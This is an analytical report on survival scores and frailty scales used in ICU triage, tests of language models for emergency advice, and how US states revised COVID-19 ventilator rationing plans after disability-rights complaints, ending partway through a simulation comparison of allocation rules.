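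Repeating the score might improve its predictions. Esmaeili Tarki, Afaghi and colleagues (2023), in *Serial SOFA-score trends in ICU-admitted COVID-19 patients*, followed 1,057 patients in Tehran and found an AUC of 0.57 for the score at admission and 0.77 for the average over four days. At least half of the patients whose scores rose in the first two days died, compared with 7% to 12% of those whose scores fell. But doctors can calculate the four-day average only after four days of intensive care, so it can't help them decide who gets a bed in the first place. The paper also reports that each extra year of age multiplies the risk of death by 5.3, which would give a 74-year-old about 150 times the risk of a 71-year-old. That can't be right, which is a reason for caution about the other figures. In Stockholm, changes in SOFA predicted deaths poorly, with AUCs below 0.6.

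A score can predict survival well for every group, and a cutoff based on it can still affect the groups unequally. Black and white COVID patients in the Yale hospitals with similar scores died at similar rates. But an earlier study of the same patients found that Black patients had 1.5 times the odds of scoring 6 or more, even after adjusting for age and several other factors, so a cutoff of 6 would have excluded more of them.

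### SOFA-2

In October 2025, an international group published a revised score, SOFA-2, based on 3.3 million intensive care admissions in nine countries (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*). They changed several cutoffs and added drugs and machines that were rare or unknown in the 1990s. The AUC for death in intensive care was 0.79, compared with 0.77 for the original score. Ranzani and colleagues aimed to describe organ failure more accurately, not to build a better predictor. They did not test the score outside intensive care, so it is still untested in emergency departments, where much triage happens.

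In the Stockholm data, SOFA-2 performed very slightly better than the original SOFA across all patients (0.81 against 0.80) but slightly worse among the sickest (0.62 against 0.64), which is not encouraging for its use in triage.

The revision also changes many patients' scores. In a set of American records, 40% of patients scored lower on SOFA-2 than on the original, typically by three points, and 11% scored higher. In Stockholm, 60% scored lower. If a hospital's software vendor installs SOFA-2 and the hospital keeps its old cutoff of 6, its triage rule changes, perhaps without anyone having decided to change it.

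Both versions normally count a missing test as a normal result. In Stockholm, 28% of patients had no liver result on their first day. Counting a missing result as normal makes sense if doctors skipped the test because they saw no sign of liver trouble. But in an overwhelmed hospital, the test may be missing because nobody had time to do it, and the patient will then look healthier than they are.

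### When a stable disability scores as acute illness

The Glasgow Coma Scale adds together 1 to 4 points for opening the eyes, 1 to 5 for speech and 1 to 6 for movement. A woman with cerebral palsy who doesn't speak but is fully alert and follows instructions gets 4 + 1 + 6 = 11 even when she is healthy, which raises her SOFA score by two points.

The table compares her with a patient who speaks. Both have pneumonia and are equally ill.

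| Organ system | Reading | SOFA, patient who speaks | SOFA, patient who doesn't speak | SOFA-2, patient who doesn't speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen ratio of 250 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Circulation | Average blood pressure of 65 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine of 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Liver | Bilirubin of 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood clotting | Platelets of 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brain | Glasgow score of 15 or 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
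| Total | | 4 | 6 | 3 |

Under the original SOFA score, only the woman with cerebral palsy reaches the cutoff of 6. Both patients score 3 under SOFA-2, because the new rules let clinicians use movement alone when they can't assess speech. Anyone who can make a thumbs-up, fist or peace sign scores 0 on the brain component.

This is an improvement, but it depends on someone applying the rule. Software that reads a Glasgow total of 11 from the record will still add two points. The rule does not help a person whose disability also prevents those gestures. If the best response a clinician sees is the patient pulling away from pain, SOFA-2 adds two points.

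Kidney disease causes a similar problem, because SOFA-2 always gives a patient on long-term dialysis four points, the same as someone whose kidneys failed yesterday. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025), in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, credit the revision with separating long-standing problems from new ones, but its scoring table does not do this for dialysis. Hincapié-Osorno, Jaimes and Bouma (2026), in *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress*, welcome the fixed score because hospitals used to handle such patients inconsistently. Scoring these patients consistently is useful in research, but it does not make the four points a fair measure of their risk.

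Mistaken SOFA-2 points can substantially raise a patient's predicted risk of death. In Ranzani and colleagues' data, each extra point multiplied the odds of dying in intensive care by about 1.38. If software applied that average to a patient whose true risk was 10%, two mistaken points would raise the estimate to 17% and four to 29%. Long-term dialysis does make a serious infection more dangerous, so at least some of the four points are correct, but perhaps not all of them.

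US officials noticed the problem during the pandemic. HHS's *Interim Guidance on Critical Care Resources Allocation for Direct-Service IHS Hospitals* (2021), written for the Indian Health Service, warns that existing speech or movement disabilities can worsen a patient's score even when they have no bearing on short-term survival. ASPR TRACIE's *Template*, a model plan from a federal information service for emergency planners, goes further and calls SOFA inappropriate as the main way to allocate scarce treatment. It cites poor prediction and the failure to separate old kidney damage from new. (The template is not official federal policy.)

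Switching to another score won't necessarily help. According to *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care*, three other widely used scores, APACHE II, SAPS II and SAPS 3, also include the Glasgow scale. Dropping the brain score would remove the part of SOFA-2 that, of the six, best predicted death in Stockholm. A better correction is to score the change from the patient's usual state. If the woman's Glasgow score is normally 11 and it is 11 today, she gets no points, and if it falls to 8, she gets some. The software then needs a description of her usual state, which often only she and those who live with her can supply.

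### Frailty scores

Frailty scores are based on the theory that people with little physical reserve are less likely to survive intensive care. Canadian researchers published the Clinical Frailty Scale in 2005, using a study of more than 2,000 older people. A clinician rates how the patient was about two weeks before falling ill, not how they look in the emergency room. At level 5, people need help with tasks such as finances and heavy housework. At level 6, they need help with all outside activities and often with bathing. At level 7, they depend on others for all personal care but are not close to death.

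Testing the scale on COVID patients is difficult when doctors also use frailty to decide who goes to intensive care. If frail patients then die more often, some of the difference may reflect the treatment they didn't get.

Needing help with daily tasks helps predict survival in old age because it is usually a sign of poor underlying health. An 85-year-old who has begun to need help with washing and dressing often has weak muscles, poor nutrition and several failing organs. A 30-year-old with an old spinal cord injury may need the same help but have a healthy heart and kidneys. Read literally, the scale puts both at level 7. Researchers developed and tested it mainly in people over 65, so there was little evidence about what a 7 meant for the younger person's survival. British guidance now warns against using it for younger people or for those with stable lifelong disabilities.

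A clinician who sees the 30-year-old can decide that the scale doesn't apply, but an automated frailty index is calculated without that check. The electronic frailty index, which Clegg, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2016, is the fraction of 36 listed problems that appear in a patient's family-doctor records. A score above 0.12 means mild frailty, above 0.24 moderate and above 0.36 severe. The list includes heart failure and falls, but also poor vision, poor hearing, mobility problems and a need for care.

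A person with a lifelong disability might have entries for limited activity, mobility problems, a need for care, incontinence and poor vision. These five entries give a score of 5 ÷ 36 = 0.14, or mild frailty, even if the person has no disease that is likely to kill them. Four more entries would raise the score to 0.25, or moderate frailty. Clegg and colleagues designed the index for people aged 65 to 95, but software can calculate it for anyone with a record. The score also depends on how often someone sees a doctor, because problems are recorded at visits, so a frail person who avoids doctors may be scored as fit.

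The two kinds of score can therefore disagree about the same patient, and a study that validates one does not validate the other. If a vendor offers "frailty" as an input, the buyer should ask which score it is and whether a person or a program assigns it.

### Machine-learned mortality models

Experts chose the cutoffs in the original SOFA. Raschke and colleagues instead used a fairly simple statistical model to set the weights in C-TIME, their score for COVID patients who are about to go on a ventilator. They started with 25 items and kept the 11 that were significantly related to death. C-TIME had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.59 for SOFA. Its median predicted risk was 71%, close to the 65% of patients who died or went to hospice.

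The comparison somewhat favors C-TIME because the researchers tested it in the same hospitals and months in which they built it. Some of its items describe what doctors did as well as how sick the patients were. Patients who died had spent a median of eight days on masks or other breathing support before going on a ventilator, compared with two days for survivors. Long waits were more common when hospitals were overcrowded. The formula's predictions could be misleading at a hospital that puts patients on ventilators earlier or later than these hospitals did.

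Many patients with a high predicted risk of death survive, even when a score is well calibrated. C-TIME gave 486 patients a risk of at least 75%, and 87 of them lived. Of the 141 with a risk of at least 90%, 13 lived. An accurate score would produce about these numbers. A rule that denied ventilators to everyone with a risk of at least 75% would have denied them to 87 people who survived.

Newer models use more complicated formulas and more data, but the data often come from few hospitals. *ICU mortality prediction via multimodal learning on MIMIC-IV clinical data*, for example, uses a database that *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* describes as holding records from a single Boston medical center between 2008 and 2022. A model trained on these records also learns that center's habits in admitting patients, ordering tests and ending treatment.

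A model can also have a respectable overall AUC while missing most patients with a dangerous condition, if that condition is rare in the hospital's records.

### Language models in emergency triage

Published tests of language models have often set the easier task of deciding whether someone needs emergency care at all. In early 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service from OpenAI, on cases written by doctors. It missed more than half of the emergencies, and it advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill within hours or days, to see a doctor in a day or two.

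In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to six models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health. They asked each model how likely the patient was to need emergency care and, in a separate query, what the patient should do. The leading models ranked the cases very well, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency room. Other models caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the other patients there.

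Yamin and colleagues argue that ChatGPT Health failed mostly because it required too high a probability of an emergency before recommending emergency care. The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, a patient should go whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If an unnecessary visit is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10 in 11, or about 91%. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary visit, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without sending more of the other patients to emergency care. Even allowing for its high threshold, however, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have made possible.

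The main analysis included 64 emergencies, but the study used 16 versions of each case, varying details such as the patient's race and sex. The 64 therefore seem to cover only four medical problems, and a model that failed on one of them would lose 25 percentage points. When the researchers added hundreds of cases, most of which doctors had been unsure about, the AUCs fell to between 0.88 and 0.94. That is still impressive for written cases, but real patients seldom arrive with such a clear description.

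Most of the models also had poor calibration. A hospital can work around this by setting a threshold that gives good decisions on its own past cases, but the stated probability remains wrong, so no one should repeat it to a patient. A model's accuracy at spotting emergencies is also no evidence that it can predict who will survive weeks on a ventilator.

### Predictions that make themselves true

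All of these predictions depend on records of who lived and who died, and doctors' expectations affect those records. Suppose 100 patients have the same severe brain injury, and 30 of them would survive if doctors continued life support. The doctors expect a bad outcome and withdraw life support from 80 patients, who all die. Of the 20 who continue, six survive. The records now show 94 deaths in 100 patients.

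A model trained on these records will predict a 94% risk of death, although the risk with continued treatment is 70%. Doctors who trust the prediction will keep withdrawing life support, and about 94% of the patients will still die. Researchers who then validate the model will find nearly perfect calibration. The AUC may also improve, because treatment stops for the patients with the highest predicted risk.

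C-TIME learned partly from past decisions to stop treatment. Raschke and colleagues counted patients as having died if doctors removed the breathing tube and discharged them to hospice. This applied to only 47 of the 2,440 patients, but deaths in the hospital can also follow a decision to stop treatment. The researchers suggest using C-TIME to help with end-of-life decisions, so past decisions to stop would influence new ones. Lobo and colleagues warn that cultural differences in end-of-life care may affect SOFA-2's calibration too.

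Some decisions to withhold treatment never appear in the record. ASPR TRACIE describes "implicit triage," in which a doctor withholds treatment without telling the family that this is a choice. In its example, a doctor doesn't put an elderly patient on a ventilator and says it "wouldn't help," even though the prognosis is unknown. Michael Hickson's family and his hospital still disagree about whether further treatment could have saved him, but a database would record only that a man with quadriplegia, a brain injury and pneumonia had died.

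Patients' own choices also affect survival predictions. Someone who would hate to spend weeks on a ventilator may refuse it and die. That death can lower the model's predicted survival for a similar patient who wants every available treatment, so that patient's estimate partly reflects someone else's values.

### How each fault would show in a validation study

Most of these faults are visible to a buyer who asks for the right comparison.

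| Fault | What to look for |
|---|---|
| The score can't separate very sick patients | The AUC drops when researchers include only patients who would compete for the same bed |
| The predicted risks are too high or too low | Predicted and actual deaths differ, especially near the cutoff |
| A stable disability adds points | Fewer disabled patients die than the score predicts |
| The frailty score doesn't suit younger people | The study has few patients under 65, or its predictions fail for them |
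| The score counts missing tests as normal | More patients with missing tests die than the score predicts |
| The model reflects one hospital's habits | Calibration worsens at other hospitals or in later years |
| The language model has seen only tidy written cases | Accuracy drops on real patients' own descriptions |
| Withdrawing treatment makes predictions come true | An ordinary validation study may show nothing wrong |

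Errors that affect a small group are easy to miss. In a hypothetical study of 1,000 patients, a score predicts a 20% risk of death for everyone. Of the 980 patients who speak, 196 die, as predicted. Of the 20 who don't speak, two die, although the score predicted four deaths. The totals, 200 predicted deaths and 198 actual ones, make the score look very accurate, even though the risk it predicted for the smaller group was twice the observed death rate. Two deaths are far too few to prove that the score is wrong for this group. Researchers would need to combine data from many hospitals, and those hospitals would have to record disability in a usable form.

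Detecting self-fulfilling predictions requires a different kind of study. At a minimum, researchers should report how many deaths followed a decision to limit treatment, along with the timing and reasons for each decision. They can also test the model in places where doctors rarely withdraw life support, or hide its predictions from the doctors treating the patients. Excluding every patient whose doctors stopped treatment is not enough, because those patients were probably sicker than the rest and survival would look too likely without them.

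## Writing the rule for a shortage: crisis standards of care in COVID-19

A survival score ranks patients, but a hospital also needs a rule for turning the ranking into decisions. The rule must specify who is eligible, what counts besides the score, how ties are broken, and whether a patient already on a ventilator can lose it. Anyone who builds a triage plan into software must make these choices too, or copy someone else's. Many US states had written triage rules before 2020, with little public attention. Clinicians and bioethicists did most of the drafting. In 2020 and 2021, disability organizations challenged about a dozen of these rules.

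### Whom to exclude

The bluntest rule is a list of conditions that disqualify a patient before anyone calculates a score. *COVID-19 and Biomedical Experts* cites a review from early 2020 that found public ventilator guidelines in 26 states, and reports that 11 of the 26 excluded some adults and eight excluded people with severe, irreversible neurological injury or disease.

According to an excerpt in Stanford Health Policy's *Respecting Disability Rights During a Pandemic and Other Emergencies*, Alabama's 2010 criteria denied ventilators to people with severe or profound intellectual disability (which the criteria called "mental retardation"), moderate or severe dementia, or severe brain injury. Utah ruled out people with advanced neuromuscular disease if they needed help with daily activities or long-term ventilator support. Some of these conditions make death more likely, but an intellectual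 disability doesn't in itself stop a ventilator from working.

Many of the lists came from a 2004 influenza plan in Ontario, which excluded conditions for a poor chance of surviving the acute illness, heavy use of resources, or a poor chance of living long afterwards. *The Treatment of Disability under Crisis Standards* (Ne'eman et al., 2021) compared 58 plans from 35 states and traced one of the copied exclusions to its origin. That exclusion barred people with cystic fibrosis whose lung function was below 30% on a standard breathing test, supposedly because more than half of them would die within one or two years. The evidence was a 1992 study that used patient data going back to 1977. Research published in 1998 had already found that such patients lived longer, six years before Ontario wrote its plan and more than twenty before American hospitals prepared to apply the cutoff to COVID patients.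 A buyer of triage software should ask for the source and date of every threshold in it.

The University of Pittsburgh (2020) published a model hospital policy with no list of excluded conditions. The university argued that such a list would imply that many people's lives were "not worth saving" and would be too rigid for a pandemic in which shortages come and go. Suppose a hospital has 40 free ventilators and 45 patients who need one, ten of whom have an excluded condition. If those ten are excluded, 35 patients get ventilators and five ventilators go unused, whereas if all 45 are ranked instead, 40 patients get one. But in a severe shortage, a patient who always ranks last gains little from being eligible.

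### Which score, and who applies it

Most of the plans ranked the remaining adults by SOFA. One argument for using a score is that it limits doctors' discretion. Persad (2020), a law professor who had helped write one of the leading proposals for allocating ventilators, argued in *Disability Law and the Case for Evidence-Based Triage in a Pandemic* that doctors who decide quickly and without guidance are more likely to be biased than doctors who must justify each decision by the same medical criteria.

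But criteria applied consistently can still be systematically wrong about some patients, as with the extra SOFA points for a person who has never spoken. In its revised plan of June 2020, Tennessee told hospitals to adjust the score when a patient's underlying disability would distort it. Massachusetts went further that October and allowed hospitals to give patients with chronic kidney disease no more than two of the four kidney points, partly because the disease is more common among Black patients. Rhode Island applied the same idea to trials of treatment, noting that some disabled patients may need longer on a ventilator before they show improvement.

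New York's 2015 guideline assigned the decision to a triage officer or committee instead of the patient's own doctor. *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* explains that the doctor examines the patient and the officer decides. Persad would also hide the patient's name, race and any disability irrelevant to COVID-19 treatment from the people deciding. This should reduce prejudice, but it can also conceal the reason a score needs correcting. An officer who sees only a SOFA score of 6 can't know that two of the points come from cerebral palsy. Somebody who knows the patient has to correct the score before it reaches the officer or an AI advisor.

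### Near-term survival or later years

New York's guideline counted only a patient's chance of surviving the acute illness. Its goal was to save the most lives, and it excluded predictions about later years on the grounds that they would let in personal bias and opinions about quality of life. The University of Washington Medical Center instead aimed for "healthy, long-term survival," which it said meant giving more weight to young, otherwise healthy patients than to older, chronically debilitated ones (quoted in Bagenstos, *Who Gets the Ventilator?*, 2020).

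Many plans tried to combine saving lives with saving years of life. Suppose a rule gives each patient 1 to 4 points for organ failure, adds 2 points for anyone likely to die within five years of leaving the hospital, and treats the lowest total first. A patient with moderate organ failure and serious heart disease scores 2 + 2 = 4. A patient with worse organ failure and no other disease scores 3 and goes first, despite being less likely to leave the hospital alive. Persad notes that the leading proposals ranked saving years below saving lives, but adding the points can reverse that priority.

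Persad defended counting later years by arguing that lifespan, unlike quality of life, is a fact that doctors can check against outcomes. Persad held that patients deserve deference about how good their lives are but have no special knowledge of how long they will live. That seems generally right, and it is a useful limit on what a patient's account can establish, but doctors' predictions may still be poor. Ne'eman and colleagues point out that clinicians often lack expertise in uncommon disabilities, and that survival with cystic fibrosis or HIV improved greatly after activists won money for research.

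A triage rule can compromise between predicting survival to hospital discharge and predicting survival for decades. Persad preferred short-term predictions for ethical reasons but thought the law allowed longer ones. Medical Xpress' *COVID-19 crisis triage* (2020) describes a proposal by Solomon, Wynia and Gostin to use survival to one year. In December 2020, the National Academy of Medicine, the American Medical Association and other national groups chose a narrower standard, the likelihood of dying before discharge or "imminently after" it. A practical advantage of this narrower standard is that a hospital can check its predictions within weeks.

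Some plans also gave lower priority to patients expected to need a ventilator for a long time. If one patient needs it for 20 days and two others need it for ten days each, giving it to the first can mean saving one person instead of two. Ne'eman and colleagues concede that ignoring expected time on a ventilator will sometimes save fewer people, but they argue that disability law already accepts some inefficiency for the sake of equal access. They also doubt that a hospital can predict during a surge what each patient will need in two weeks. *Valuing lives*, a 2011 legal commentary, had warned that such a rule might be unlawful where a disabled patient needs extra days to get the same benefit, though it said the argument grew weaker as the extra time grew longer.

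### Ties

Coarse scores produce many ties. If a plan sorts 60 patients into three priority groups and there are 30 ventilators, the ventilators will usually run out partway through a group, so the tie-breaker can determine who in that group survives.

Utah's revised plan of August 2020 used age as a criterion. The usual defense is that a younger person has had less chance to live, an intuition that Bagenstos calls widespread but not universal. Groups representing older people objected, and Utah dropped the provision in November. Medicare Agent News (2020) reports that the state replaced it with random allocation among patients whose short-term prospects were equal. A lottery doesn't require judging whose life is worth more, and software can run one easily, provided the hospital keeps a record showing that it was run only once.

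### Taking a ventilator from one patient for another

A hospital that never reassigns ventilators will give many of them to whoever arrives first. *Investigating Ethical Tradeoffs in Crisis Standards of Care* lists New York, Maryland and Colorado among the states whose protocols allowed reassignment. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* describes New York's rule as requiring reassessment after 48 and 120 hours. A patient who was getting worse could then lose the ventilator to someone with better prospects.

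Arizona's plan did the reverse and expressly prohibited taking a ventilator from a person using it, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Crisis Standards of Care*. The federal notice about the plan also restricts the grounds for "re-allocation" of scarce resources, so the ban may not have covered everything. The Network adds that reassigning a ventilator could expose a hospital to lawsuits even in a declared emergency.

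*Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation* reports that members of the public were reluctant at first to accept ever reassigning a ventilator from one patient to another. After discussion, most accepted it if the first patient was not significantly improving and the ventilator might save someone else, and they wanted a fixed timetable so that doctors couldn't act arbitrarily. Some still thought it unfair to withdraw a ventilator from a patient who had already qualified for it.

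Some people who use their own ventilators every day feared that if they went to a hospital for any reason, staff could take their machine for other patients. Reynolds, Guidry-Grimes and Savin (2020), in *Against Personal Ventilator Reallocation*, called taking a personal ventilator a direct assault on a person's bodily integrity. The practice would also discourage ventilator users from going to the hospital when they are sick. An inventory system that counts every ventilator in the building as available would wrongly include these personal machines.

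### The complaints and what changed

On March 28, 2020, the Office for Civil Rights at the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reminded hospitals that disability law still applied during the pandemic. Hospitals could not deny care because of stereotypes, assessments of quality of life, or judgments about a person's relative worth. Disability organizations had begun filing complaints that week, and the office settled them state by state.

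Alabama's case came first. HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020) reports that the state had already issued new guidelines in February, but the 2010 criteria were still on some of its websites and it was unclear whether they applied. Alabama agreed to remove them, to say publicly that they were not in effect, and not to write similar provisions again.

Eight days later, HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020) announced that Pennsylvania would no longer automatically give people lower priority because of particular disabilities. The office closed the case even though, as Persad pointed out, the state's revised plan still tried to save years of life as well as lives. Its agreements covered more by June, when HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020) described a plan that stopped considering long-term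 survival, required adjustments to the survival score and protected patients' personal ventilators.

Utah's agreement in August added a protection for patients' choices. According to HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020), hospitals could no longer impose blanket do-not-resuscitate policies to save resources, steer patients into giving up life-sustaining treatment, or make further care depend on signing a particular advance decision. Without such a rule, a hospital can ration care without appearing to by persuading patients to refuse treatment. An AI advisor that raises comfort care only with low-scoring patients could have the same effect.

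The table shows which changes each federal notice reported. The North Carolina agreement of January 2021 also covered two regional plans in Texas and the Indian Health Service.

| Plan | Ended exclusion or automatic low priority for a diagnosis | Dropped long-term survival | Limited use of expected treatment time | Required score adjustments | Protected personal ventilators | Barred pressure to refuse treatment |
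|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama, April 2020 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Pennsylvania, April 2020 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Tennessee, June 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Utah, August 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| North Carolina and others, January 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arizona, May 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

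The office closed the Alabama, Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Utah cases without finding liability, so the agreements show what the government asked for and what states would accept, not what a court would have decided. The Center for Public Representation, a legal advocacy group behind many of the complaints, therefore overstated the effect of the Tennessee agreement when it said the agreement made clear that several common rationing policies were illegal discrimination.

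Ne'eman and colleagues measured how far the changes spread. They gave each plan up to five points, one each for having no exclusions, prohibiting the use of long-term survival, prohibiting the use of resource needs, adjusting scores, and protecting personal ventilators. By January 2021, 17 of the 35 states had revised their plans. Those that last revised between February and May 2020 looked much like the states that never revised, and the 12 that revised later scored higher. States rarely moved the other way, although Vermont added exclusions, and Alabama, Arizona and New Mexico added long-term survival. (Arizona removed it again in May 2021, after the study ended.)

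Late revisions differed clearly in every area except long-term survival. This may be partly because Ne'eman and colleagues counted anything beyond a few weeks after discharge as long-term, so a state that cut its horizon from ten years to six months would show no change. The index measures agreement with disability groups' positions, which the researchers openly share. It does not measure whether a plan would save more people.

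### The planners and their critics

The two sides agreed on more than the complaints suggest. Mello, Persad and White (2020) wrote *Respecting Disability Rights* as triage planners, and White was the lead author of the Pittsburgh policy. They accepted that states cannot set aside antidiscrimination law in an emergency and opposed excluding whole categories of disabled patients. Persad also rejected quality-of-life judgments. On the other side, Ne'eman and colleagues accepted ranking patients by their relative chance of surviving the present illness and reported that the major disability groups considered such ranking legal.

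Bagenstos, a law professor who represented some of the complainants, argued for a stricter limit. He would let a disability count against a patient only if it prevents the treatment from working or will kill the patient very soon whatever happens. He accepted that a bus company may refuse to hire a blind person as a driver, because they can't drive safely. But he argued that choosing which patients get ventilators requires value judgments about what to maximize, and that doctors' judgments about disability are unreliable. In one study he cites, 17% of health care providers imagined they would have an average or better quality of life after a spinal cord injury, while 86% of people with such injuries said they had one.

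Persad answered that a bus company may also consider epilepsy, which makes an accident more likely but not certain, and that transplant programs already consider the chance of survival. The reply works well for near-term survival. Saving lives is a much less controversial aim than saving the lives doctors think are good, and the spinal injury figures are evidence against quality-of-life judgments, not against measuring who survives.

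Persad also argued that ranking by prognosis would probably save more disabled people than a lottery. Suppose 200 patients need 100 ventilators and will die without one. Half have an 80% chance of surviving on a ventilator, and half have a 20% chance. A lottery would save about 50 people, and ranking by prognosis would save about 80. If 40 of the patients with the better chance and 60 of the others are disabled, the lottery would save about 22 disabled people and the ranking about 32.

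Ne'eman and colleagues replied that civil rights belong to individuals, so a gain for some disabled people can't excuse discrimination against others. In the example, the 60 disabled patients with poorer prospects would each have a 10% chance of surviving under the lottery and none under the ranking. Hellman and Nicholson (2020), in *Rationing and Disability*, also considered the aim of saving the most lives flawed, and proposed reserving some resources. If the hospital set aside 20 of its ventilators for patients with poorer prospects, it would save about four of them but lose about 16 others who would otherwise have survived. Some people will think it fair to accept this loss so that everyone has a chance, but the loss is large.

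Persad's arithmetic also depends on an accurate score. Suppose the score wrongly puts 20 of the 40 disabled likelier survivors in the lower group, and their ventilators go to nondisabled patients with a 20% chance of survival. The ranking still saves 68 people, compared with 50 under the lottery, but only 16 of them are disabled, fewer than the lottery would have saved. A hospital that measured only total survival would not notice this loss of disabled survivors.

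Bagenstos complained more broadly that ventilators were scarce because governments had chosen not to stockpile enough, and that disabled people had little say in that choice but would bear most of the harm. This is a good reason to buy more ventilators and to include disabled people in writing the plan. It doesn't help a triage officer allocate the ventilators that exist, and Persad was right that past injustice is a poor reason to save fewer people now.

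### England's frailty guidance and do-not-resuscitate decisions

England's best-known dispute was about a bedside guideline. On March 20, 2020, NICE advised hospitals to assess every adult's frailty on admission, using the Clinical Frailty Scale, and to consider whether intensive care was appropriate for those who scored 5 or more. Many autistic people and people with learning disabilities would score that high because they have always needed help with daily tasks, even if they are physically healthy.

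Families and disability charities protested, and some threatened legal action. On March 25, five days after publishing the guideline, NICE amended it to say that doctors should not use the scale for younger people or for people with stable long-term disabilities, learning disabilities or autism, and should assess them individually. A hospital that had built the first version into its admission software would have needed to notice the change and update the software just as quickly.

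Do-not-resuscitate decisions caused a longer-running problem. Under such a decision, staff do not try to restart the patient's heart or breathing. It should not affect other treatment, and it should follow a conversation with the patient or, if that is impossible, with people who know them. During the first wave, doctors reportedly applied these decisions to whole groups, such as the residents of a care home.

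The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, investigated and published its findings in March 2021. Care providers told it of more than 500 do-not-resuscitate decisions since the start of the pandemic that nobody had discussed and agreed with the person, a relative or a carer. Not all of these were blanket decisions, and the figure covers only what providers knew and reported. An AI advisor may mistake a do-not-resuscitate entry in a record for the patient's own wish and recommend less treatment for someone whom nobody asked.

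### Rationing without an activated plan

A state or hospital normally has to activate its crisis standards before using them, and even then it may only stretch staff or move patients. Arizona activated its standards in the summer of 2020, and Alaska and Idaho did so during the surge of autumn 2021. Bagenstos wrote in May 2020 that American hospitals seemed to have got through the first wave without overt rationing. *No protocol and no liability*, a survey from the first months of the pandemic, found no plan in Georgia, Hawaii or Illinois.

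Rationing can happen outside formal standards. When Utah revised its plan in August 2020, Governor Gary Herbert said he didn't expect to need it. By early December, Medicare Agent News was reporting that "informal rationing" had begun in the state's overwhelmed hospitals. NDRN (2021), the national network of disability rights agencies, describes providers who made allocation decisions outside any formal standards. Neither account gives the number of patients affected, which would be hard to find out because a doctor who quietly decides not to offer a bed leaves no triage score or appeal.

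In interviews for *Inequitable care delivery toward COVID-19 positive people of color*, participants described providers who skipped critical care for disabled patients because they believed those patients' lives were less worth living. Some participants had noticed that colleagues feared losing their licenses if they openly discriminated by race, but spoke freely about treating patients differently because of disability. Interviews can't establish how common this was, but they do suggest that a hospital should record when it refuses intensive care and why, before it declares an emergency as well as after.

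## Testing an allocation rule before and after it is put to use

American hospitals rarely applied their ventilator rules openly in 2020 and 2021, so there are almost no real results to examine. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) mentions a single case of ventilator rationing in the city in the spring of 2020. Researchers have instead tested the rules on the records of patients who received ventilators. A hospital can do the same with its own records before adopting a triage rule, and it should keep checking the rule once it is in use.

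### How a triage simulation works

A simulation starts with patients who all went on a ventilator, so the researchers know who survived with one. They then pretend there were fewer ventilators, apply the rule to the scores in the patients' records, and count how many of the survivors would have gone without one. Suppose ten patients needed ventilators, six of them survived, and the simulated hospital has only five machines. A lottery would save three people on average. If the rule selects five patients of whom four survived, it saves one more than the lottery's average.

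This method's main weakness is that nobody knows what would have happened to the patients who lose their ventilators. Researchers usually assume that they all die. Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, defend this assumption for the Boston-area hospitals they studied, where doctors were by then ventilating patients only after other breathing support had failed. The assumption is less safe for a hospital that ventilates patients earlier.

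Assuming that every patient without a ventilator dies can exaggerate the number of deaths and also make the worse of two rules look better. Imagine 100 moderately ill patients, of whom 90 would survive with a ventilator and 60 without, and 100 severely ill patients, of whom 50 would survive with a ventilator and none without. There are 100 ventilators. If the moderately ill patients get them, 90 people survive. If the severely ill patients get them, 110 people survive, 50 on ventilators and 60 without. A simulation that counts every patient without a ventilator as dead would show 90 survivors under the first rule and 50 under the second, so the first would look better even though it saves 20 fewer people.

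Simulations also include only patients who had a ventilator, so they leave out anyone who declined one. They therefore can't show how many ventilators a hospital would free by first asking patients whether they wanted one.

### The gain over a lottery

The clearest comparison of rules comes from Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation*. They used 3,707 admissions in which a patient went on a ventilator, all from a hospital system in Rochester, New York. About 73% of the patients survived to discharge. The researchers drew random pairs of patients and gave each pair one ventilator. The rule being tested decided which patient got it, with a lottery to break ties. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

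| Rule | Patients who survive | Extra survivors per 1,000 patients, compared with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 36.3% | 0 |
| Maryland: SOFA in four bands, plus severe other illness | 37.1% | 8.5 |
| New York: SOFA in three bands | 37.6% | 13.1 |
| Exact SOFA score | 38.0% | 16.6 |
| Colorado: SOFA in four bands, plus other illness and age | 38.9% | 26.3 |
| Age in ten-year bands | 39.2% | 29.1 |

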